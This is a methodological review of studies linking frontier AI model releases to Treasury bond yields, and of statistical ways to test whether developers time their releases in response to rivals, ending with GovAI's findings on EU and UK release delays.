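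Andrews and Farboodi spell out what each of their tests assumes about a short list of model release dates. Their study doesn't test whether developers race, but anyone who treats model releases as events has to work with much the same list.

### Why bond yields might reflect beliefs about AI

A bond's yield is the annual return an investor earns by buying the bond at today's price and holding it until it matures. Someone who expects AI to make them far richer in 20 years has less reason to save now, and so does someone who thinks AI may kill everyone. Borrowers must then offer a higher return to attract savings, so both beliefs should push long-term yields up. Uncertainty about future income should push yields down, because it leads people to save more as a precaution.

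A Treasury bond pays a fixed sum, so its price doesn't depend directly on AI companies' profits. Studying bonds therefore avoids one source of confusion in the share-price studies. Andrews and Farboodi use ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS, Treasury bonds whose payments rise with inflation.

### Separating releases whose windows overlap

The main analysis follows yields from 30 trading days before each release to 30 after, and a shorter version uses 15 days on each side. The long window starts early because some outsiders see models in advance. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its public release.

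Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the study's 38 months contain only about 800 trading days. The average trading day therefore falls in more than two windows, and the average trading day in 2025, which had 16 release dates, falls in nearly four. Even with the shorter windows, one can choose at most 13 of the 30 dates without any two windows overlapping.

Andrews and Farboodi deal with this by estimating all the windows together, an approach they take from Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*. Their regression is

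Δy_t = Σ_τ Σ_j α_j · 1{t = τ + j} + ε_t

Here Δy_t is the change in a bond's yield on day t, τ runs through the release dates, and j runs through the days of the window. The indicator 1{t = τ + j} is 1 if day t comes j trading days after release τ, and 0 otherwise. The coefficient α_j is the typical change in the yield j days after a release, and ε_t is everything else that moved yields that day. Adding up the α's from the start of the window gives the cumulative effect.

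Suppose releases A and B come one day apart, and each window runs from the day before a release to the day after. In the first case, each release lowers yields by 4 basis points on its own day. In the second, A lowers them by 8 and B has no effect.

| Day | Day relative to A | Day relative to B | Yield change if effects are equal | Yield change if only A matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | outside window | 0 | 0 |
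| 2 | 0 | −1 | −4 | −8 |
| 3 | +1 | 0 | −4 | 0 |
| 4 | outside window | +1 | 0 | 0 |

If the releases have equal effects, yields fall by 8 basis points over each three-day window, so a simple average gives an effect of −8, twice the true figure. The regression treats the change on day 2 as a release-day effect plus a day-before effect, and the change on day 3 as a release-day effect plus a day-after effect. Only the true values, α₋₁ = 0, α₀ = −4 and α₁ = 0, fit all four days.

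When only A matters, no set of α's fits exactly, because the regression uses the same α's for every release. The best fit is α₋₁ = −2, α₀ = −4 and α₁ = +2. These sum to −4, the true average of −8 and 0, but the path is wrong. It includes a fall of 2 basis points on the day before a release, which looks like leaked news, and a rebound on the day after, neither of which happened.

Andrews and Farboodi acknowledge this weakness. If effects differ across releases, each coefficient mixes effects from different days, and they argue that an imperfect correction for overlap is better than none. That seems right for the total effect. But they find that yields start to fall up to 15 days before a release, and because so many windows overlap, the previous release could have caused some of that early fall.

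### The permutation test

The next problem is judging whether the fall is larger than chance would produce, because ordinary formulas for standard errors are unreliable in samples this small. When Björkegren checked them with random dates, the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 91 to 92 percent of the time.

A permutation test avoids those formulas by comparing the real result with results from fake event dates. Andrews and Farboodi draw random trading days 5,000 times, keeping the real number of releases in each year (one in 2022, six in 2023, seven in 2024 and 16 in 2025), and rerun the regression each time. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the real one if releases had no effect. If only 5 percent of the fake estimates are lower than the real one, the two-sided p-value is about 0.10, because the test also counts equally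 extreme results in the other direction.

The comparison is fair only if developers choose release dates within a year as if at random. Andrews and Farboodi point out that this assumption fails if one developer brings forward a release because another has just launched. This is a problem for research on racing, which studies that very behaviour.

If releases bunch together more than the fake dates do, the real estimate is based on fewer separate stretches of time and is noisier than the fake ones. If bunching doubled its variance, a test designed to give a false alarm 5 percent of the time would give one about 17 percent of the time. If developers instead avoid releasing close to one another, the test would give false alarms less often than intended.

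Andrews and Farboodi tested whether releases were spread evenly over the days of the week and found no significant departure, although only two of the 30 fell on a Friday. This test doesn't show whether releases cluster within a month. Five of the 30 dates fall in the four weeks from 30 January to 27 February 2025, but we need the analysis of release timing to determine whether releases cluster.

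### The time-shift test

The time-shift test keeps the release dates fixed, including any bunching, and shifts the yields. Andrews and Farboodi move the whole yield series forward or backward by up to 199 trading days and rerun the regression after each shift. If releases move yields, the estimate from the correctly aligned data should be unusual compared with the shifted estimates.

Neighbouring shifts produce almost the same estimate, so 398 shifts provide much less information than 398 independent draws. The test allows for this by dividing the number of more extreme estimates by 200 instead of 399, which roughly doubles the p-value.

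This test allows developers to react to each other, but it requires daily yield changes to behave the same way throughout the period, which is also doubtful. In *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025), an early version of the paper, Andrews and Farboodi ended their sample at the end of 2024, partly because tariff announcements and other changes in US economic policy began in 2025. If those changes made the bond market behave differently, shifting yields from 2025 onto release dates from 2024 is not a fair comparison.

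The test also requires 199 trading days of data after the last release. Andrews and Farboodi therefore drop every release after 7 July 2025, including GPT-5, which leaves 22 of the 30 dates. A weaker result could reflect the different assumption or the smaller sample.

### Using forecasts to sort the releases

A disappointing model might shift expectations in the opposite direction from an impressive one. To separate the two, Andrews and Farboodi use Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events. One question asks when a single AI system will pass a demanding set of tests that includes robotics and an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to tell the system from a human. They label a release "faster" if the median forecast moved closer to the present between 15 trading days before the release and 15 after, and "slower" if it moved further away. This gives 17 faster dates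 and 13 slower ones.

The third test uses the size of these revisions as well as their direction. It ranks the releases by how far the forecast moved and by how far yields moved, then calculates the correlation between the two rankings. It also randomly reshuffles the forecast revisions 5,000 times to show how large a correlation chance would produce. For ten-year Treasury bonds over the shorter window, the correlation is 0.50, so yields tended to fall more when forecasts moved closer.

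Reshuffling is valid only if every ordering was equally likely, and overlapping windows undermine that assumption. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash on 30 January 2025 and OpenAI released o3-mini the next day, so the two windows share 30 of their 31 days. Their yield changes and forecast revisions must therefore be almost identical. The test counts them as two observations, although they are close to one. A correlation of 0.50 has a p-value of about 0.005 with 30 independent pairs, but about 0.06 with 15.

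### What the tests found

The paper examines 12 series of yields, seven for ordinary Treasury bonds and five for TIPS, so there are 12 chances of a false alarm. Andrews and Farboodi correct for this by comparing the most extreme of the 12 estimates with the most extreme one from each set of fake dates or shifted yields. They also note that doubling the smaller p-value gives a single figure covering both window lengths, which is shown in the last column.

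| Releases and test | 15 days each side | 30 days each side | Both windows together |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, permutation | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.078 |
| All, time shift | 0.080 | 0.150 | 0.160 |
| Faster, permutation | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.014 |
| Faster, time shift | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
| Slower, permutation | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1 |
| Slower, time shift | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1 |
| All, rank correlation | 0.003 | 0.441 | 0.006 |

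The fall in yields around all releases together is significant at the usual 0.05 level in the permutation test but not in the time-shift test. Even in the permutation test, it is significant only with the shorter window, and not after allowing for the choice of window. The evidence is stronger for the faster releases, with a p-value well below 0.05 in the permutation test and just above it in the time-shift test.

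Several checks support the faster result. Andrews and Farboodi dropped every possible set of one, two or three dates, partly because GPT-4 and Claude 1 were released on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. The direction never changed, though dropping some sets of two or three made the result statistically insignificant. The fall also appeared in 2022–23, 2024 and 2025 taken separately. At long maturities, it remained significant after they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news.

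The contrast between faster and slower releases is easy to overinterpret, because one estimate can be significant and another insignificant without the two differing significantly. The rank test compares them more directly, but overlapping windows affect it too, and it detects no difference over the longer window. There is moderate evidence that yields fell around releases that impressed forecasters, but weaker evidence that the releases caused the fall.

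### Why yields might fall

Faster AI progress should raise yields if it makes investors expect either rapid growth or extinction, so a fall in yields is puzzling. In the simplest economic model, everyone can insure against every risk, and bond yields reflect expectations about total consumption. Under that model, the average release either lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, given a standard assumption about risk aversion, or lowered the perceived annual probability of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. Extreme outcomes include both catastrophe and an end to scarcity, because money becomes worthless to investors in either case. Over 30 releases, these changes add up to 1.47 and 2.93 points.

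Andrews and Farboodi find the figures surprisingly large and the model implausible, and they discuss three alternatives. One is that AI may shift wealth towards shareholders, so people who buy safe bonds expect to consume less even as the economy grows. Another is that AI may enrich wealthy households, which save much of what they gain and so push interest rates down.

The remaining possibility is that AI makes US government debt safer, because faster growth brings in more tax. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026), in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth, if markets fully priced it in, would raise the value of that debt by $1.3 trillion and lower yields by about 70 basis points. At that rate, a fall of 10 basis points would need only about 0.014 percentage points of extra growth. A similar fall in yields could therefore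 mean that investors expect slightly more growth or noticeably less. Andrews and Farboodi found little movement in the price of insurance against a US government default, which counts against this explanation but doesn't rule it out.

None of these accounts explains why yields fell after good news about AI but did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the "slower" releases weren't bad news. On a separate Metaculus question, about whether AI would match human intelligence before 2040, the probability rose by an average of 0.5 points around slower releases and 1.3 points around faster ones. Nearly all of that difference comes from 2022 and 2023, because forecasters already put the probability above 95 percent by late 2023.

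For race models, yields could at most provide weak evidence of how much investors think AI will change the economy. They contain no information about how the gains would differ between the first developer and the second, which determines the incentive to race.

### How the list of events changed

A short list of release dates depends on many choices, as three versions of the paper show. The July and September 2025 versions covered five developers, including DeepSeek, and only the years 2023 and 2024. They selected developers that had a model in the top ten of a popular ranking on 29 June 2025. The 2026 version instead selected developers by how often they appeared near the top of that ranking between May 2023 and August 2025. OpenAI had a model in the top five in every snapshot, xAI in 47 percent and DeepSeek in 4 percent, so this version left out DeepSeek.

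| | July 2025 | September 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI, xAI | the same five | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, xAI |
| Release dates | 17, of which 15 usable | 17, of which 15 usable | 30 |
| Main statistic | mean change | median change | regression |
| Fake dates drawn from | whole sample | whole sample | the same calendar year |
| Longest main window | 15 days each side | 15 days each side | 30 days each side |
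| Implied fall in annual probability of an extreme outcome, per release | 0.132 points | 0.208 points | 0.098 points |

Some individual dates also changed. Grok 1.5 moved from 28 March to 15 May 2024, so its two 31-day windows share no trading days. The old list dated OpenAI's o1 model to 5 December 2024, while the new one uses the date of its preview, 12 September. Gemini 2.0 moved from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025, the date of Gemini 2.0 Flash. Of the 14 non-DeepSeek dates in the old list, 11 remain in the new one.

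Each change is defensible, and a researcher could reasonably prefer a preview to a full launch or the reverse, but these choices can affect the results. The July 2025 version used the mean and reported a p-value of 0.032 for ten-year Treasury bonds over the 15-day window. The September 2025 version used the median of the same events and got 0.150. For 30-year bonds, the p-values were 0.025 and 0.038, so the choice didn't change the conclusion. Each version reported the other statistic in an appendix.

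Andrews and Farboodi also acknowledged that the results weren't what they had expected. They had thought that yields would move by unusually large amounts around releases, in either direction. In 2025 they found no sign of that, but the ordinary-sized moves they did find tended to be downward. If they had committed beforehand to testing only their original expectation, their headline result would have been that they found no significant effect. The fall in yields may well be real, but it needs to be confirmed with new releases because they noticed it in the data rather than predicting it.

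### Open-weight releases and the opposite result

Widening the list of releases changed the result in Björkegren's study. He added open-weight models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others to an earlier version of the list, giving 24 closed releases and 23 open-weight ones up to August 2025. Thirty-year Treasury yields were 17.6 basis points lower 15 trading days after a closed release than 15 days before it, relative to the trend. After an open-weight release, they were 12.8 basis points higher. With both kinds together, the effect was close to zero.

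The gap of 30.4 points is the strongest statistical result in his study, with a p-value below 0.01. He checked it by pooling the real release dates and randomly relabelling them as open or closed, and the real gap was still unusual compared with the gaps this produced. The evidence for a rise after open-weight releases was weaker, with a p-value of 0.06, and in some checks the rise was hard to distinguish from the trend.

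Investors might expect open-weight models to spread through the economy differently, perhaps because more companies would borrow to invest in them. Björkegren also says the pattern could be consistent with investors responding to a race between open and closed systems. But open and closed models use similar technology, and he accepts that release dates may coincide with unrelated market movements.

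Overlapping release windows make that possibility hard to dismiss. OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. Their windows share 29 of 31 trading days, so actual yields can't have risen much over one and fallen much over the other. For such pairs, the regression can distinguish open from closed releases only through the few days that differ and the pattern estimated from other releases. But Björkegren's simple medians also show yields moving in opposite directions, by about ten basis points each way, so the result isn't purely a product of the regression.

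Andrews and Farboodi ran their own check with Meta and DeepSeek included, which raised the number of dates to 44. Yields still fell for the faster releases, though with weaker significance. They did not add Alibaba, Mistral or the open-weight models from Google and OpenAI. Whether yields fall when developers release models therefore depends partly on which developers are counted. The lists differ even among closed models. Björkegren includes OpenAI's o3 in April 2025 and leaves out GPT-4.1, released two days earlier, while Andrews and Farboodi do the opposite.

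### How small an effect could 30 releases reveal?

Statistical power is the probability that a study will detect an effect that is really there. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. With a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, the smallest average effect that a study can detect with that power is

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√n

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome from one event to the next, and n is the number of independent events. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent target.

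Suppose a researcher measures how a company's shares react to rivals' releases, and the abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percent across events. With 30 independent releases, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × 2/√30, or about 1.0 percent.

Now suppose the releases come in ten clusters of three, and outcomes within a cluster have a correlation of 0.5. The variance of the average rises by a factor of 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 2, so 30 releases carry as much information as 15 independent ones. The smallest detectable effect becomes 2.8 × 2/√15, or about 1.4 percent. The study would miss a real effect of 1 percent about half the time, so a finding of "no significant reaction" would be weak evidence that there was none.

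The same arithmetic suggests that bond studies have too little statistical power. If we assume that yields typically move by 6 basis points a day, they vary by about 33 points over 30 days. The smallest detectable effect is then about 17 points with 30 independent releases and about 24 with 15. Even with 30 releases, a study would detect a true fall of 10 points less than 40 percent of the time. An estimate would have to be at least 12 points to be significant, so any study that found a significant fall would overstate its size.

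### What would help

More releases would help most if they came at new times. In the example of ten clusters, doubling the releases in each cluster from three to six raises the effective number only from 15 to about 17, and adding still more to those clusters could never raise it above 20. Adding ten new clusters of three instead would raise it to 30. Developers now release models more often than they did in 2023, but more frequent releases also overlap more, so the evidence grows more slowly than the number of models.

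More data would not remove a bias that comes from release timing, such as a habit of launching when markets are calm or just after a particular kind of economic news.

Longer windows catch leaks and slow reactions, such as the crash in Nvidia's shares a week after the release of R1. But going from 31 to 61 trading days also multiplies the noise by about 1.4, so the longer window improves the test only if it captures at least 40 percent more of the effect. It didn't improve the test in the bond study, where the corrected p-value for all releases rose from 0.039 to 0.132. Longer windows also overlap more, and only about ten of the 30 dates could have separate 61-day windows.

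Pre-registering the event list would limit the researcher's discretion. The researcher would publish in advance the rule for dates and windows, which share-price studies also need, along with how to choose developers, what counts as a major release, whether previews count, how to treat two launches in the same week, and which statistic will decide the result. Readers would then know that nobody had chosen Grok 1.5's date or the median after looking at the yields. Pre-registration is less useful for past releases, because anyone can already look up what yields did. It would work best for the next 30 releases, which would take about two years at the 2025 pace.

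But registration can't stop developers from choosing their own dates. If OpenAI brings a launch forward because Google has just announced one, even a perfectly registered list will treat the two launches as independent events.

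## Whether developers time their releases to each other

If OpenAI moves a launch because Google has announced one, their release dates should show a pattern that companies acting independently would rarely produce. Release dates are public and, unlike share prices, exist for private companies too. To use them, a researcher has to decide which models count and which of a model's several dates to record, and estimate how close together the dates would fall if developers didn't react to each other.

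### Which models and which date

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) recommends that release records track four milestones separately: the announcement, hosted access through the developer's own service, publication of the weights, and deployment. For Kimi K3, Moonshot published the weights 11 days after it opened hosted access. The hosted-access date matters more for competition over customers, but rivals could not examine the model's weights until they were published.

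A list of general releases would leave out models that developers make available only to selected organisations. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) reports several such models in the first five months of 2026, including Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber. Rivals knew about these models and could have reacted to them.

Datasets also give different dates for famous models. Different versions of Andrews and Farboodi's list give two dates for OpenAI's o1, and a table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, gives a third, 17 December 2024. Andrews and Farboodi date Google's Gemini 2.5 to 25 March 2025, while Epoch AI dates it to 31 March, a six-day difference that is serious in a study of whether developers react within a week.

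Epoch AI's data can also undercount recent releases. Its *Data on AI Models* describes a weekly automated search, which staff supplement by hand. Major models should appear within two weeks, but staff add some others only during later literature reviews.

### How often developers release models

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026) has the broadest count, with 223 releases by ten developers, but it repackages one person's tracker and so needs some caution. *The Release Clock*, Segreto's personal newsletter, counts only flagship models from seven developers. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports how long each model stays at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

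Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, measured the pace of individual developers more carefully, to get a realistic figure for a simulation. They took eight developers' test results from Epoch AI's archive and calculated how long each took to beat its own best score. They dropped four tests whose results didn't track distinct model releases, and stopped counting improvements on three others once the leading models had reached the ceiling. On the remaining 20 tests, the median developer beat its own best score every 2.5 to 3.3 months, depending on the kind of capability. The company medians were 2.6 months for OpenAI, 2.9 for Anthropic, 3.0 for xAI, 3.6 for Google and 4.8 for Meta, though Meta had usable results on only nine tests.

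| What counts as a release | Source | Typical interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any language model from ten developers, 2025 | Keenable | 4.3 days |
| A flagship model from seven developers, 2025 | Segreto | 14 days |
| A major flagship update from four developers, 2025 | Andrews and Farboodi (16 dates in 365 days) | 23 days |
| A model that takes first place on the Epoch index, since February 2024 | The Decoder | about 7 weeks |
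| A model that beats its own developer's best score, 2023–26 | Dave and colleagues | 2.5 to 3.3 months |

Releases have become much more frequent. Keenable's industry-wide interval between releases was 17.4 days in 2023, and Segreto's fell from 38 days in 2023 to 8 in the first half of 2026. But an industry-wide interval also shrinks when new developers enter. Three developers that each launch every 90 days produce a launch every 30 days on average, and nine produce one every 10 days, even though none has sped up. A race hypothesis is about the pace of each developer, so the figures from Dave and colleagues are better suited to testing it. But they are averages over several years, so they don't show whether any company's pace changed.

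The trend also depends on the measure. Keenable reports that the gap between successive benchmark leaders, averaged over five records at a time, fell from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 a year later. It then rose to 28 by July 2026, while Segreto's flagship launches were still speeding up.

### Did releases cluster in 2025?

Andrews and Farboodi list 16 release dates in 2025: six from OpenAI, four from Anthropic, and three each from Google and xAI. The rough test below checks whether different developers' dates cluster. Its arithmetic does not come from a published study.

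Sixteen releases form 16 × 15/2 = 120 pairs. In 27 of these, both releases come from the same developer, which leaves 93 pairs from different developers. Fifteen days lie within a week of any given date, counting the date itself, so two random dates in a year fall within seven days of each other about 15/365, or 4.1 percent, of the time. Allowing for the ends of the year lowers this to 4.07 percent, so random dates would produce about 93 × 0.0407 = 3.8 close pairs.

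The list has seven:

- Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, 30 and 31 January
- Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 17 and 24 February
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5, 24 and 27 February
- Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, 5 and 7 August
- GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1, 12 and 17 November
- GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, 12 and 18 November
- Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, 17 and 18 November

The Poisson distribution applies when many unlikely events occur independently. If the average count is m, the probability of exactly k events is e^(−m)·m^k/k!. With m = 3.8, the probability of seven or more events is about 9 percent, so random dates would produce this much clustering in roughly one year in eleven.

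The result is sensitive to small changes in the list of releases, which can add or remove close pairs. An eighth close pair would have lowered the probability to about 4 percent. Borri and colleagues date Gemini 2.0 to December 2024, which would put it outside the year. Andrews and Farboodi include Claude Opus 4.1 but leave out Claude Opus 4.5, which Epoch AI dates to 24 November 2025, within a week of both Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro.

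| Version of the list | Pairs from different developers | Expected within 7 days | Found | Probability of at least that many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 93 | 3.8 | 7 | 9% |
| Gemini 2.0 moved to December 2024 | 80 | 3.3 | 6 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 added | 105 | 4.3 | 9 | 3% |
| Both changes | 91 | 3.7 | 8 | 4% |

There is a good case for including Claude Opus 4.5, but that decision should be made before seeing the first row. The result also depends on the width of the window. Four pairs fall within three days, compared with 1.8 expected, and the probability of this happening by chance is about 10 percent. Within two weeks there are eight pairs, compared with 7.2 expected, so the clustering disappears.

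Even the 9 percent is uncertain, because the Poisson formula treats the pairs as independent. GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 came out five days apart, and Gemini 3 Pro followed Grok 4.1 by a day, which automatically put it within a week of GPT-5.1 too. Two coincidences therefore count as three, and high counts are more common under random dates than the formula predicts. Counting only the gaps between consecutive releases avoids this problem. Six of the 15 gaps are a week or shorter and separate releases by different developers, compared with about 3.3 expected under random dates, and the probability of a count that high is again around one in ten.

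A better test would shift each developer's whole release calendar by a random amount, thousands of times. This would preserve the spacing between each company's own releases, which the random-date calculation ignores. The test still could not distinguish developers reacting to each other from developers sharing a reason to launch in November.

### Reasons to launch near a rival, or to avoid one

A count could be close to chance even if developers respond to each other's releases. Some might launch in a rival's week to take some of the attention while others avoid busy weeks, and the two effects can cancel out.

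Smaller developers' models do seem to get less attention when many are released together. *Racing to Release* (Liu, Kang and Yang, 2026) studied 66,935 adaptations of popular base models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. When twice as many adaptations of the same base model came out in one week, each received about 4.5 percent fewer likes. A model that came out a month later than another received about 3 percent fewer, assuming that the study uses natural logarithms. But Hugging Face reports only total likes to date, and later models had less time to collect them. The study controls for downloads, but this probably removes only part of the bias. It examines whether good timing is rewarded, and doesn't test whether developers moved their releases to benefit from it.

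Frontier developers may get little immediate commercial reward from answering a rival's launch. MIT FutureTech's *What Model Releases Do and Don’t Tell Us* describes work by the economist Andrey Fradkin and colleagues on usage data from OpenRouter. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, demand moved sharply away from its own Sonnet 3.5, while rivals' models lost little or nothing at the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro also won users quickly without displacing many other models. Switching models is very easy on OpenRouter, so if launches took customers from rivals, the data should show it. These findings weaken one motive for answering a launch within days, though developers may also want attention from journalists, investors or potential employees.

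### A hazard model

Counting close pairs ignores which developer moved first. A hazard model uses the order by asking whether a rival's release changes the daily chance of one's own:

h_i(t) = h_0(a) · exp(β·R_i(t) + γ·X(t))

Here h_i(t) is the chance that developer i releases a model on day t, given that it hasn't done so already. The baseline h_0 depends on a, the number of days since the developer's last release, and so represents its product cycle. R_i(t) is 1 if a rival has released a model in the past seven days and 0 otherwise. X(t) stands for known common influences, such as a conference that week, and γ is their effect.

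The coefficient β measures how a rival's launch changes a developer's daily chance of releasing a model. If β is zero, the launch makes no difference, and if it is 0.69, the daily chance doubles, because e^0.69 is about 2. A developer that releases six models a year has a daily chance of about 1.6 percent, or 11 percent over a week. Doubling the daily chance raises the weekly figure to 21 percent. A negative β would mean that developers wait for a rival's launch to pass.

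The 2025 dates allow a crude estimate that leaves out the baseline and the common influences. Four developers over 365 days make 1,460 developer-days, of which 289 came one to seven days after a rival's release. Developers released six models on those days and ten on the other 1,171. The daily rates are 2.1 and 0.85 percent, so a release was about 2.4 times as likely in the week after a rival's. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 0.9 to 6.7, so the data are compatible with no reaction and with a very strong one. This estimate adds no independent evidence because the six releases come from the same clusters as before.

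To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a given β, a researcher needs about

2.8² / (p(1 − p)β²)

releases, where p is the share of time that falls in the week after a rival's launch. With p at 0.2, as in 2025, detecting a doubling takes about 100 releases. That is more than six years of data at the 2025 pace. A broader list would reach 100 sooner by adding minor models, but rivals are less likely to react to those.

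### Self-exciting processes

The other design comes from the study of events that trigger further events, such as earthquakes and their aftershocks. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, review these models, in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. A version for several developers is

λ_i(t) = μ_i + Σ_j Σ_k α_ij · ω · e^(−ω(t − t_jk))

λ_i(t) is developer i's release rate on day t, and μ_i is its background rate. The date t_jk is that of developer j's k-th release, and the sums cover all releases before t. The number α_ij is how many extra releases by i one release by j directly triggers, on average, and ω sets how quickly the effect fades.

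Suppose that developer i has a background rate of 0.016 releases a day, α_ij is 0.2 and ω is 0.1. Immediately after j's launch, i's rate rises by 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 to 0.036. The increase halves in about a week. Over time, five launches by j lead directly to one extra launch by i on average. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020) connects this model to hazard rates by treating the background and each earlier event as competing causes of the next event. A release by i immediately after j's launch therefore has a 0.02/0.036, or 56 percent, chance of being a reaction to it.

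This model can represent chains in which A's launch prompts B's and B's prompts C's, which the simple hazard model can't. But it treats a reaction as an extra release. A developer that hurries out a finished AI model has only brought forward a launch it would have made anyway, and it should be less likely to launch another soon afterwards. A realistic version would therefore need a developer's own launches to lower its launch rate. *Bayesian hierarchical modelling of sparse count processes in retail analytics* (2018), a paper on daily shop sales, gives a day-by-day equation in which past events can raise or lower the chance of new ones.

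No published study appears to have fitted either a hazard model or a self-exciting process to the release dates of frontier AI models. The closest application is *Coupled-NeuralHP* (2026), which models AI patent publications in eight fields of technology and lets activity in one field raise the rate in another. It models fields rather than companies, so it can't show whether one company reacts to another. It also approximates part of the calculation on a monthly grid, which would be too coarse to capture reactions that last a week.

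Fitting such a model to release dates would not settle whether developers react to each other. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) explains that a stable self-exciting process can also be described as a set of clusters, each starting from one background event. A common shock produces clusters too. If a new technique led three developers to launch within two weeks, a researcher who assumed a constant background rate would estimate a positive α even though none of the developers had reacted to another's launch.

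### Product cycles and shared calendars

Two developers with regular release schedules can appear to react to each other by coincidence. If A launches every 90 days, B launches every 91, and B's first launch comes one day after A's, then B's next three launches follow A's by two, three and four days. For most of a year, B seems to be responding to A, though each keeps to its own schedule. Dave and colleagues' median gaps between releases for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are within half a month of one another, so these developers' launches could also fall close together for a while by coincidence.

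Shared calendars make coincidences more likely. Developers may aim for the same technology conferences, and listed companies may want something to show before they report earnings. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of Chinese releases around the Lunar New Year in February 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, ByteDance's Doubao 2.0 and Zhipu's GLM-5. It interprets the wave as implicit coordination, because each laboratory knew that its competitors would release in the same period. But people in China spend more time online during the holiday, so each laboratory could have chosen it without thinking about the others. The paper also lists OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex among Western releases that followed, but its system card is dated 5 February, 11 days before Qwen 3.5 was released.

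Conferences and holidays have known dates, so a researcher can include them in X(t). Chip generations and research advances are harder to include. Developers that receive new chips in the same quarter may finish training in the same season, but outsiders don't know when each company's chips arrived or when it started using them.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, are an example of a shared research advance. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index then rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. Once OpenAI had shown that the method worked, a rival had good reason to build a reasoning model even if it didn't care about being first. The rival's launch would respond to OpenAI's discovery but wouldn't be evidence of a race.

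### Moving a launch and speeding up development

A model's launch date is the sum of two parts:

D = F + W

A model's launch date depends on when the developer finishes the model and how long it then waits to launch. A rival's launch might shorten the wait by days if the developer brings forward an announcement. Finishing the model months earlier takes more computing power, more staff or a smaller project. Only finishing earlier is racing in the strong sense, because it makes the capability itself arrive sooner. A shorter wait can still matter for safety if the developer would have used the time for tests.

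The speed of an apparent reaction helps to show whether it was one. S&P Global (2026) wrote that Google's Gemini 3 release "kicked off a flurry of model announcements", first Claude Opus 4.5 and then GPT-5.2. These came 6 and 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro. Neither interval is long enough to develop a frontier model from scratch, so Google's launch could at most have sped up the final stages of work already well advanced. Internal emergency orders after a rival's launch are better evidence of a change of plan than the order of release dates.

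Researchers need to look beyond the first interval to tell whether a developer has moved one release forward or sped up its development. Suppose a developer normally launches every 90 days. If it brings one finished model forward by ten days and leaves its later schedule alone, the next two intervals are 80 and 100 days, and the average stays at 90. If it cuts ten days from the development of each model, every interval is 80 days, and capabilities arrive progressively earlier than originally scheduled.

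Lengthening the hazard model's window from seven days to 90, to capture faster development, would leave almost nothing to compare. From 30 January 2025 until the end of that year, all four developers were within 90 days of a rival's latest release on nearly every day, so the variable R would nearly always be 1. A researcher could replace R with a measure of how far the developer had fallen behind, which does vary, but the test scores behind that measure also depend on the developer's own release schedule.

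### Finding the causes of delays

GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, tried to find out why particular launches came late. Its researchers compared the US, EU and UK dates of 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The developers delayed or withheld 11 percent of the releases in the EU and 7 percent in the UK.

Comparing one model across markets removes much of the product-cycle problem. By the time a developer launches in the United States, it has finished the model, so a later European launch reflects a longer W, not a later F. EU users got the web version of Claude 3 Opus 71 days after US users did, but Anthropic gave software developers in both places access on the same day, so the model was evidently ready.

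The reasons for the delays are less certain. Using public sources, GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data-protection rules on training with personal data. It attributes nine to other causes, such as limited computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, leaving three without a clear cause. GovAI acknowledges that regulation may not have been the only reason in the 56 cases, and its report has not gone through formal peer review.

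Press coverage can make such findings sound firmer. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) quotes study co-author John Lidiard as saying that European regulation "led frontier AI companies to sometimes delay model releases". It also reports that technology companies increasingly blame EU rules for late launches. They may be right, but companies that want looser rules have a reason to blame regulation even when a product is simply not ready. A researcher who relies on their statements may be measuring strategic rhetoric (statements made to influence an audience) rather than the companies' real reasons for delay.

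GovAI also found that delays became less common over time. It suggests that developers may have become better at complying with the rules and keener to sell everywhere, or that regulators may have made the rules clearer. The overall decline fits both explanations, but it also fits a third, that stronger competition made it more expensive to leave European customers to a rival.

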